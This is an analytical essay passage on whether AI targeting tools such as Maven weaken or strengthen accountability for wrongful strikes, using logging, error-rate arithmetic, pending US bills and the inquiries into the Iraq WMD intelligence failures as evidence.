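If weak accountability is an old problem, it matters what critics are comparing AI with. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that they have an idealised soldier in mind. He cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions, particularly in combat.

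He adds that honest mistakes go unpunished, even when they are grossly negligent. A soldier who attacks an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank commits no war crime. Neither does a drone operator who attacks a funeral after mistaking the mourners for Taliban fighters.

Heller also thinks critics overstate the problem of many hands. Extra people are a problem only if they prevent a court from holding anyone responsible, and they may even make it easier to hold someone responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but a programmer who tested it may have known, and a court could convict the programmer. This works only if somebody knew and investigators can prove it.

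Bo argues that governments do not have to accept the existing gap. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly address intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some mistakes are inevitable. Governments could change at least the first two. Following Hathaway and Khan, she asks whether people use the word "mistake" too readily, to conceal failures of the whole system. She also cites research on aviation, where people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. If the same happens in targeting, blame will fall on the nearest operator even though others had more control.

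Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the comparison between humans and machines is an empirical matter. If decision-support software helps soldiers identify targets more accurately, it reduces harm to civilians. Automation bias is a problem only when the software gives wrong advice, and the danger with correct advice is that officers will ignore it.

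This reply is about accuracy more than accountability, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose that human targeting leads to 100 errors and somebody answers for ten of them, while targeting with AI leads to 50 errors and somebody answers for one. The number of errors for which nobody answers falls from 90 to 49. Heller asks whether machines would make such errors more often than humans, so by his test AI has improved matters. But the chance that somebody answers for any given error has fallen from 10% to 2%, and that is the rate to compare when asking whether AI helps officials escape accountability.

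### Whether speed and scale make the habit worse

Even if AI offers officials no new kind of excuse, it could make the old ones work more often. Crootof grants that AI can spread the effects of bad data and human bias with unprecedented speed and scale, and Filler says that it magnifies the consequences of weak command judgement. This could weaken accountability as well as cause more harm. If errors multiply and the number of investigators stays the same, a smaller share of errors will get a serious inquiry. Officers also have a better excuse for a mistake if they had a minute to decide rather than a week.

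Armed forces were rushing, and producing too many targets, well before they had modern AI. Baker gives several examples:

- During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used about 20,000 sensors and a computer centre in Thailand to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.
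- During the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA nominated only one, and the strike on it hit the Chinese embassy. Each reviewer had relied on the previous check, so a single error looked like several confirmations.
- In 2003 Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. None of them killed its intended target.

These cases show that pressure for speed and volume led to errors before AI, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone was held accountable for those errors. The Vietnam case also involved computers in Thailand, so it is an awkward example of purely human failure.

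The figure of a thousand decisions an hour with AI was a goal, not a record of what happened in Iran. The White House's count of targets struck there averages about 14 an hour around the clock, so officers may have had much longer than 72 seconds for each target.

Some of Baker's evidence counts against the idea that nothing has changed. He cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre that directed strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers who led some of the shifts there stopped to reconsider the risks before approving attacks, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. This is only an observation about one centre, and the British officers also worked under stricter rules. But if armed forces use software to cut out such pauses, they also lose people who might have objected at the time and told an inquiry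 about it later. A team of 20 is easier to question than a staff of 2,000, but some of the work has moved to engineers and contractors, who may be harder for a military investigator to reach.

Filler answers that responsibility moves to the people who set the rules and limits in advance. He is probably right that they deserve the blame, but the aviation research gives some reason to doubt that they will receive it. An inquiry into one strike is likely to begin with the people who handled it, and it may never reach the general who decided how many targets they should process in an hour. The objection therefore seems to refute the claim that AI makes no difference, but it does not refute the claims that the excuses are old and that governments could refuse to accept them.

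### How the cases could support or refute this view

If blaming AI repeats the old habit of blaming intelligence, officials will explain errors in much the same way whether or not software was involved. Penalties will be about as rare as before and will fall on people of about the same rank. Officials will mention AI only when it helps them, so they may not mention it when they can already blame an outdated record. Inquiries that set out to find responsible people will usually find some, even when AI was involved.

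Officials' statements cannot test this view if both blaming AI and keeping quiet about it count as confirmation. Outcomes are a better test. It would count against the view if governments penalised fewer people and published fewer findings after errors involving AI than after similar errors without it.

Even that result could have another cause. The Pentagon closed its offices for reducing civilian harm before it used Maven in the war on Iran. A department that had lost interest in reducing such harm might also have punished nobody for an error by human analysts. It would be fairest to compare errors made with and without AI under the same administration, but the public record may contain too few of them.

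## The view that AI makes responsibility easier to trace

Some people involved with targeting software think it leaves better evidence than human judgement does. After a strike based on an analyst's assessment, investigators have only what the analyst wrote down and what people remember. Software can save the data it used, what it recommended and the name of everyone who acted on the recommendation. These records would help with the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contributed to a decision.

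Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Maven, described this argument to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). People had told her that Maven tags every piece of data, so an investigator could trace everything, and that headquarters can now watch what operators at the front are doing. She thinks this has less to do with AI than with combining data in one place. She seems to be right, because a database without AI could keep the same log. AI itself adds a numerical score for each target and an error rate that testers can measure.

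### What a good log would contain

Suppose a system proposes the warehouse from the earlier example as a target, and the strike kills workers in a building that held no missiles. A good log would show which version of the database record the system used, which model was running and what score it gave. It would also show who opened the file, for how long, and who approved the strike. With a stored copy of the data, investigators can see what staff could have known that day, even if someone has since corrected the record.

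*Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes records produced by a system, such as this log, from records about it, such as test reports and purchasing decisions. Records about the system matter at least as much, because they can show who chose to use it and what they knew about its faults.

Stored data can also show what kind of error occurred. In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) separates bad data from bad systems. If the database listed the warehouse as a missile store, a human reading it would probably have made the same mistake, and the people who maintain the database should answer for it. But a system may start from a correct observation, such as fighters using one civilian vehicle, and wrongly treat all similar vehicles as targets. Then the people who designed, tested and authorised the system should answer for the error.

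Santoro warns that it may be impossible to reconstruct how a model reached an unexpected result. Investigators could then know that the model mislabelled a clear image, but not why. This is a serious problem for engineers but perhaps a smaller one for accountability, because a forum can still ask who tested the model on such images and who put it into use after seeing the results.

### Setting a threshold and pressing an analyst

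Many systems give each possible target a confidence score, and someone has to set the threshold, which is the score a target needs before the system proposes it. The software can store the threshold, the date it changed and the name of the person who changed it.

Politicisation means shaping intelligence, openly or by pressure, to suit what decision-makers want. A leader who wants a firmer conclusion can ask the same question several times or send a draft back for more work. An analyst who eventually deletes the word "possibly" may not be sure whether new evidence or fatigue was the reason. Investigators have to infer the pressure from people's recollections, which often conflict. Lowering an AI system's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 similarly lets weaker evidence through, but it leaves a specific number for investigators to check, which human judgement does not.

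Investigators who rely on the recorded threshold may still blame the wrong person. A general can demand twice as many targets without mentioning the threshold, and the log will show only that a technician lowered it. A confidence score of 0.9 also means that the system is right 90% of the time only if tests have shown this. Without such tests, a commander learns little more from the score than from an analyst's "high confidence".

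### How many wrong strikes to expect

A short calculation shows why error rates matter for responsibility. Suppose a system proposes N targets, a share e of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. If forces strike every target that the reviewers do not reject, then:

Expected wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | N | e | c | Expected wrong strikes |
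|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, careful review | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Lower threshold, careful review | 2,000 | 10% | 80% | 40 |
| Lower threshold, hurried review | 2,000 | 10% | 50% | 100 |

In the first situation, the system proposes 50 wrong targets and reviewers catch 40 of them. Lowering the threshold increases both the number of proposals and the share that is wrong. The reviewers then have more to check, so they are likely to catch a smaller share of the wrong targets. In the last row, there are twice as many proposals and ten times as many wrong strikes.

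An officer who approves one target in the first situation faces a 1% chance that it will lead to a wrong strike, and can honestly say that an error came as a surprise. The person who ordered the whole campaign cannot say this, because the expected number of wrong strikes across all 1,000 proposals is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. Errors that share a cause, such as an outdated database, tend to cluster, which makes a campaign with no errors more likely but does not change the expected total.

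This weakens the defence that nobody could have known. Matthias's objection that statistics guarantee nothing may excuse the officer who approved one target, but not the people whose decisions determined the total number of errors. Commanders decide how many targets they want, whoever sets the threshold affects how many are wrong, and whoever staffs the review affects how many errors get through.

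Foreseeable harm is not always wrongful, however. If human targeting would have led to twenty wrong strikes instead of ten, choosing the software may have been right. The calculation gives a forum something specific to ask about but doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. A criminal court may also require more than a statistic. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites an appeal judgment from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that knowledge of just any risk, however low, was not enough to make a commander liable.

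In practice, the rates are often unknown or secret. Santoro describes a "denominator problem", meaning that hardly anyone compares the number of harms from AI with the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. The available figures may not be the relevant ones. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, but these were identifications of objects in drone footage, not approved targets. Israel's military disputes the error rate that journalists reported for Lavender, a system used in Gaza.

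The share of errors that reviewers catch is probably the hardest figure to find. An armed force could estimate it by adding known errors to the list and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. This is worth checking because Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026). Manson also thinks the ability to cross-check targets is eroding. An official who expands a system this much without measuring the review may truthfully claim not to know the error rate, but is still responsible for failing to measure it.

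### Comparing an analyst and a system as witnesses

An analyst can put a dissent in writing, as some did over Iraq's supposed weapons, or resign, leak a file to a journalist, or testify about what a superior wanted to hear. Any of these can start an inquiry that officials would rather avoid. A targeting system's logs can lead to one only if someone with access decides to look at them.

Analysts also forget things and have careers to protect, and nobody can find out for certain what an analyst would have concluded from a slightly different file. With software, investigators can change the file and run the system again. If the record on the warehouse was eight years old, they can change the date or remove the record and see whether the system still proposes the building as a target. They can also run the system on thousands of past targets to learn whether it often makes the same mistake.

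Re-running a system to trace an error works only if staff kept the same model, data and settings. Companies replace their models frequently, and a language model can give different answers to the same input, so re-running it may show only how often an error occurs. Asking a language model why it recommended a target isn't much use either, because its explanation is new output that may not describe what produced the recommendation.

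Malik and colleagues argue that a written record is easy to fake, while oral testimony is hard to fake consistently. Follow-up questions can expose a reviewer who never examined the file. They would therefore let oversight committees hold closed interviews with the staff who reviewed a deployment. They admit they know of no direct test of this idea in secret settings, but it is plausible, and it suggests that logs and witnesses work best together. Investigators can use a log to decide whom to question and to help check the answers.

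But AI may leave them with fewer people to question. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found that humans took part at six points in one military decision cycle. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at a fourth a human was becoming a supervisor. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. By contrast, he says, it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system made a decision. Logs cannot replace the objections that people left out of the process might have raised.

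### Who can read the records, and what they leave out

Secrecy is probably the biggest problem for this view. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson doubts that even Anthropic could fully see how the military used its model on classified networks.

Legislatures may not have access either. Malik and colleagues examined whether oversight committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia could lawfully receive notice, within 72 hours, of a decision to deploy an autonomous cyber weapon. Five of the six have some legal route to secret material, but only the US intelligence committees might be able to receive such a notice, and only for operations under intelligence rather than military authority. Australian law bars the country's committee from reviewing particular operations. The British committee can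 consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing one. A British inquiry into a past strike might therefore face fewer obstacles, but the prime minister could still veto it.

Even a complete log records little of what people thought. One officer described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Each click would appear in a log as a valid approval by a named person, which could make a careless review look like a proper one. But if the log also recorded the time of each click, it would show how long the officer spent on each target, and an officer who took two seconds could hardly claim to have studied the evidence.

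An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, warns against asking only whether an operator followed the procedure, and not whether they were still thinking clearly. It suggests that a legal officer ask the commander five questions before a strike, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Recording the answers would preserve some of the commander's reasoning, but under time pressure the questions could become a formality.

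Companies hold some of the evidence. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Maven brings outside models into Palantir's platform, which runs on Amazon's servers. An investigator may therefore need the cooperation of several companies to reconstruct one recommendation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that outside auditors can typically see little of a developer's internal logs. Governments could solve much of this problem by requiring companies, in their contracts, to give investigators access.

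The problem of armed forces investigating themselves is harder to solve. The institution that made the error usually owns the logs and appoints the investigators. If the investigators look no further than the operator who clicked, a detailed log could make it easier to create a moral crumple zone than a poor one would. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit logs to aircraft flight recorders, but treats automatically collected evidence as only one input to an audit that also needs authority and independence. The comparison is apt because an outside agency, not the airline, usually reads the recorder after a serious crash.

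### What current rules and proposals require

Civilian rules are further along than military ones. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that the records must cover model versions and the origins of datasets, which is much of what an investigator would need for a re-run.

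The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official to be accountable for each AI capability. Under the policy, nobody can transfer accountability to a technology, staff must document each handover from one accountable official to the next, and the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs must be traceable. The policy doesn't specify what a log of a strike should contain, but the article on The Cove proposes that units record the model, its confidence score, the checks that staff made and any doubts about the training data.

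US law currently focuses on systems more than on individual strikes. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026. The act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Neither requirement would show who approved a particular target.

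Several bills from 2026 go further:

- The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
- The House committee's draft would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for a use of force. It would also extend Pentagon policy to software that recommends targets.
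- Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after the attack. It would make a designated commander accountable however much AI contributed.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require commanders to verify targets with a second source for five years.

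Schiff's bill has the most detailed record-keeping rule, but it applies to autonomous and "semi-autonomous" weapon systems. The definition includes systems that point out or rank targets for an operator, so it may cover Maven. The Pentagon could argue that Maven is software, not a weapon, although Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who used it to support Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system. The bill's auditing clause gives cleared Pentagon personnel access, which would help an internal investigation more than a public one.

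Liang called the Senate draft's prospects uncertain. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include strong safeguards in the defence act. President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

### What this view predicts

If AI makes responsibility easier to trace in practice, inquiries into errors involving it should identify more of the people at fault than inquiries into similar errors without it. They should also more often identify the senior people who set the threshold, the pace or the size of the review team. Officials should find it harder to claim they didn't know, because investigators can compare their statements with the log.

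If investigators had good logs and still named only the operator, or nobody, that would count against the view. A lack of disclosure is harder to interpret. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that the Pentagon has not disclosed AI's exact role in the Minab strike. The logs may identify everyone involved, but while they remain secret, only the department under investigation can use them to trace responsibility.

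## Who was held to account for the Iraq weapons assessments

Secrecy was less of an obstacle after the 2003 invasion of Iraq because several inquiries saw the secret files and published much of what they found. The case is therefore a good test of whether blaming human intelligence protects decision-makers even when most of the facts are public.

The main justification the United States and Britain gave for invading Iraq was that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no significant stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Sir John Chilcot, who led the last British inquiry, said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) that the invasion and the instability that followed had led to the deaths of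 at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009, most of them civilians.

### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the joint view of the US intelligence agencies on a major question. Senators, not the White House, asked for the one on Iraq. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Senator Carl Levin told CIA director George Tenet in a letter on 17 September 2002 that an estimate was "imperative". The agencies finished it in about two weeks. Vice President Dick Cheney had already told veterans in August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

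The CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) contains the estimate's main judgements. The agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They admitted having "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile but put it at 100 to 500 metric tons.

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the State Department's small intelligence office, dissented at length. Its analysts saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear programme. They accepted the view of Department of Energy specialists that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought Iraq far more likely to want them for artillery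 rockets. They also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department still agreed that the nuclear programme was under way, so only the bureau dissented on the main point.

Anyone who read the classified estimate could see this disagreement. A week before Congress was to vote on the use of force, the CIA published a version for the public, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) later compared with the classified one. The public version dropped the words "We judge" from the claim that Iraq had certain biological agents, and it omitted the dissents of the State Department, Energy Department and Air Force. At most, the public learned that some unnamed specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment calls this misrepresentation by the intelligence agencies, which makes it hard to see them purely as scapegoats.

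Senior officials had less excuse than the public because they could read the full text. Members of Congress could read it too, and Senator Bob Graham urged his colleagues to do so before they voted. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although specialists at the Energy Department had been arguing otherwise for more than a year.

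### Curveball and Colin Powell's speech

The agencies' worst mistake concerned biological weapons. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out how the agencies had gone wrong. Its chairmen were Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq found that nearly all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons laboratories had come from one source, an Iraqi defector in Germany codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

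The commissioners could identify quite precisely who had failed. Defense Department staff passed on Curveball's reports without checking him. CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. In the weeks before the war, leaders of the intelligence agencies failed to tell policymakers about Curveball's flaws.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, with Tenet sitting behind him. Powell had tried to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. The speech also contained information from a second fabricator, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The WMD Commission blamed this partly on the lack of a general rule requiring agencies to recall reports from a source found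 to be lying. Much like the outdated database entry in a mistaken strike, the information stayed in circulation even though somebody knew it was bad.

Powell has the best claim of any senior official to have been misled. He said in 2005 that his speech to the Security Council was a "blot" on his record and that people in the intelligence agencies who knew better had not spoken up. His claim is weaker for the aluminum tubes, because his own department's intelligence bureau had disputed that they were meant for centrifuges. He told the Council that experts disagreed, then argued that the tubes were for centrifuges.

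### "Slam dunk"

On 21 December 2002 Tenet and his deputy showed Bush evidence that officials might present in public. According to Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004), Bush was unimpressed and asked whether this was the best they had. Tenet assured him that it was a "slam dunk", a basketball term for a shot that can hardly miss. Cheney cited the remark on television in 2006 when defending the decision to go to war.

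In his 2007 memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, Tenet wrote that he had meant only that the public case could be strengthened, and he accused officials of leaking the phrase to make him a scapegoat. The dates give him some support. Congress had authorised the use of force in October, and according to Chilcot, Bush decided in the same month as the meeting to take military action in early 2003. It seems unlikely that two words settled the matter. But Tenet had also let the public version of the estimate and Powell's speech go out with more certainty than the evidence allowed, so he was partly to blame for what people wrongly believed, if not for the war.

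Unlike software, Tenet could answer his accusers, though his answer came nearly three years after he left office.

On 14 December 2005, Bush said that much of the intelligence had turned out to be wrong, and that he was responsible both for the decision to go into Iraq and for fixing what had gone wrong by reforming the agencies. This was more candid than simply blaming the CIA, but he still attributed the error to the agencies and did not address whether he and his officials had described the intelligence accurately. He had taken a similar position in March, when, as RFE/RL reported, he endorsed the WMD Commission's conclusion that the intelligence community needed "fundamental change".

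### The 45-minute claim

In Britain, senior officials on the Joint Intelligence Committee assess intelligence for ministers. On 24 September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the committee's name, which no British government had done before. According to the dossier, Iraq could deploy some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The committee did not specify the type of weapon, and some newspapers took the claim to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus.

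Brian Jones led the section of the Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, his section was willing to keep the claim but wanted the dossier to introduce it with "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge". Jones also objected that the language on chemical agents was too certain. His superiors overruled him on the basis of a secret report that he and his staff were not allowed to see.

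Two years later, a committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that Jones had been right on both points. Its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler report, said that warnings about the thin evidence in the secret assessments were missing from the dossier. Because the dossier carried the Joint Intelligence Committee's name, "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". Using that committee's authority this way resembles Hood's strategy of arranging who formally decides, although Butler's committee thought the officials had accepted the task from good motives.

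Some people around Blair knew the case was weak. A week before publication, his chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, emailed John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, that the document did "nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat" (quoted in Aldrich, 2005, *Whitehall and the Iraq War*). The email makes it harder to argue that the intelligence left Blair no choice, but it does not show that anyone in Downing Street doubted that Iraq had the weapons. On 17 March 2003, three days before the invasion, Scarlett was still advising Blair that Iraq had them.

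Butler's committee found that the government's decision in early 2002 to take stronger action against Iraq did not result from any new development in the intelligence. That March, officials told ministers that the evidence was too weak to prove to the UN Security Council that Iraq was in breach of its obligations. The committee was surprised that nobody in government re-examined the intelligence when UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found little.

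### What each inquiry could examine

Bush and Blair each helped decide what the first inquiries would look at. Bush set up the WMD Commission in February 2004. Blair announced the Butler review the same month, and the Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD* cites a newspaper report that Bush's decision had forced Blair to do so. The table shows how much the findings about blame depended on each inquiry's remit.

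| Inquiry | What it could examine | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, July 2004 | The agencies' assessments; it postponed the question of how leaders had used them | Most key judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support; no evidence of pressure on analysts |
| Butler, July 2004 | The gathering, assessment and use of intelligence, but not the decision for war | The dossier lacked important warnings; no deliberate distortion |
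| WMD Commission, March 2005 | The agencies, but not policymakers' use of their work | The agencies were "dead wrong"; no evidence of political pressure |
| Senate committee, June 2008 | Whether leaders' public statements matched the intelligence | Most claims about weapons matched it but hid disagreements; claims of a partnership with al-Qaida did not |
| Chilcot, July 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | Unjustified certainty, failures by both Blair and the Joint Intelligence Committee, and a war that was not a last resort |

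The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reports Silberman as saying that his commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence. When reporters pressed him, he suggested that a steady stream of exaggerated reports had misled the president. Media Matters (2006), a liberal group that monitors the American press, criticised the columnist Daniel Henninger for writing that the commission had cleared Bush of lying, a question it had never been allowed to investigate.

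Their finding that nobody pressed the analysts also deserves some caution. It relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and any analyst who had changed a judgement to please a superior would have had to admit it. The Senate committee reached a similar conclusion, but three of its Democrats objected that its report played down the pressure in the months before the war.

The Senate committee had promised to examine the leaders' statements later. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* complained in 2005 that neither the committee nor the commission had done so. The report came out in June 2008, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Bush had seven months left in office. The committee approved it by ten votes to five, finding that Bush and Cheney had contradicted the available intelligence by suggesting that Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. In the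 October 2002 estimate, the agencies had judged that he would take this "extreme step" only if he were desperate, so bad intelligence cannot excuse the suggestion.

British inquiries had similar gaps. A judge, Lord Hutton, investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had spoken to a BBC reporter about the dossier. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* explains that Hutton considered the BBC's allegations but ruled that his remit did not cover whether the intelligence was reliable or whether it was strong enough to justify war. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the House of Commons wanted to question the intelligence chiefs. According to Aldrich, its chairman wrote to five senior intelligence officials and none replied.

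Butler defended his terms of reference in a press statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements* (2004), by pointing out that the inquiry into the Falklands War had not considered whether that war was right either. His committee could examine how the government had used intelligence, so its remit was wider than the WMD Commission's. The Liberal Democrats nevertheless refused to take part because they thought the terms too limited. Aldrich finds that the review avoided high-level decisions and directed most of its criticism at MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

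Chilcot sat on Butler's committee and later led the inquiry with the broadest remit. The committee's 2004 report, which he signed, criticised the presentation of the intelligence but found no deliberate distortion and blamed no individual. In 2016 he said that the government had chosen war before exhausting the peaceful options, that Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that people in government should have challenged the intelligence. Twelve years of further evidence probably explain part of the difference, but much of the 2016 criticism concerned decisions that Butler's committee had no mandate to judge.

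None of these inquiries failed because investigators could not trace the error. The WMD Commission had unrestricted access to the agencies' documents, interviewed hundreds of officials, and was able to reconstruct the agencies' errors, but it lacked permission to extend its investigation to the White House. This matters for the hope that AI will make responsibility easier to trace. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can - and Can't - Do for US Intelligence* suggests that software could have tracked how analysts' thinking changed and kept their caveats attached. Such software might well have produced a better estimate, but it would not have given the commission permission to investigate the White House.

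### Jobs, honours and elections

| Person | Part in the affair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| George Tenet | CIA director | Resigned in June 2004, citing personal reasons; received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December |
| Colin Powell | Presented the case to the UN | Left office in January 2005 |
| Condoleezza Rice | National security adviser | Became secretary of state in January 2005 |
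| George W. Bush | President | Won re-election in November 2004 |
| John Scarlett | Chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee | Became head of MI6 in August 2004; received a knighthood in 2007 |
| Brian Jones | Objected to the dossier | Retired in early 2003, before Butler's committee upheld his objections |
| Greg Dyke | Director-general of the BBC | Resigned in January 2004 |
| Tony Blair | Prime minister | Won re-election in May 2005; left office in 2007; received a knighthood in 2022 |

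Tenet's departure is the nearest thing to a penalty for the assessments, but it may not have been one. He announced it a month before the Senate committee published its critical report, and left office two days after. Five months later he received the country's highest civilian honour, which makes his departure look less like a punishment. *The Washington Post* reported in 2005 that two Army analysts who had wrongly argued that the tubes were for centrifuges had received performance awards in each of the previous three years.

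Butler's committee made a particular effort to protect Scarlett. Its members expected calls for him to give up his new post and wrote that they "greatly hope that he will not do so". Butler told the press that linking the published dossier so closely to the intelligence committee's name was a collective misjudgement, for which Scarlett should not bear personal responsibility. He was treating the problem of many hands as a reason for leniency. The Independent reported a belief that Ann Taylor, a member of Butler's committee and a former Labour minister, had helped to limit the criticism of Scarlett, but did not establish that she had.

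The quickest resignations were at the BBC, where the chairman, the director-general and the reporter who had accused the government of exaggerating the dossier all left within days of Hutton's report. Hutton had grounds for criticising the broadcast, because the reporter had said that the government probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong. However, the people who wrote the dossier kept their jobs. According to Aldrich, about half a dozen MI6 officers also left because they were unhappy about Iraq and the public use of intelligence, but none spoke out.

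The only criminal prosecutions arose from leaks. British prosecutors charged Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, for revealing an American request to eavesdrop at the UN, then dropped the case. In 2007 an American jury convicted Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, of lying to investigators about the exposure of a CIA officer whose husband had challenged the African uranium claim. Bush commuted Libby's prison sentence.

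Voters could remove leaders from office, which no inquiry could do. Americans re-elected Bush four months after the Senate committee blamed the agencies and almost four years before it reported on his administration's statements. Britons re-elected Blair, but his party's majority in the House of Commons fell from 167 seats to 66. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in 2006. Iraq hurt both leaders, though by then the continuing violence may have mattered more to voters than the missing weapons.

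### Did the agencies err, or did leaders shape what they said?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who also advised the CIA, attributes the false assessments mostly to the agencies themselves. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argues that it was reasonable to infer that Saddam had weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had deceived inspectors, and was enduring sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed. The analysts' mistake was being far too certain. They did not notice that their conclusion rested largely on its plausibility, with little specific evidence, and they took the absence of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Jervis thinks better analysis would have produced a less confident estimate, but probably not the opposite conclusion, and would not have prevented the war.

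He doubts that political pressure caused the error, partly because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed much the same. American analysts also resisted the claim that Iraq was working with al-Qaida, although officials pressed them hard on it. If pressure alone had determined their judgements, they would probably have accepted that claim too. Foreign services agreed less than he implies. Aldrich notes that German intelligence believed the weapons existed, but that the French service reportedly dismissed the threat as a myth in 2002.

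Paul Pillar was the senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he accepts that the weapons intelligence was flawed but denies that it led to the war. He argues that the administration had decided for other reasons to remove Saddam and used intelligence to justify the decision in public. His best evidence is that, before choosing war, the White House did not ask for an assessment of Iraq's weapons or of what would happen after an invasion.

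Pillar describes politicisation as mostly indirect. He says analysts knew which conclusions would be welcome, and that repeated questions about al-Qaida produced a large file on the subject, regardless of its contents. He has an obvious interest in defending his profession, but he also admits a fault of his own. He worked on the public version of the estimate and later said he regretted it.

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues that leaders politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home. An agency's open disagreement would then harm them politically, and its endorsement is valuable. He finds that assessments of Iraq in both countries became more confident during 2002, as leaders began to make their case for confronting Saddam, without enough new evidence to explain the change.

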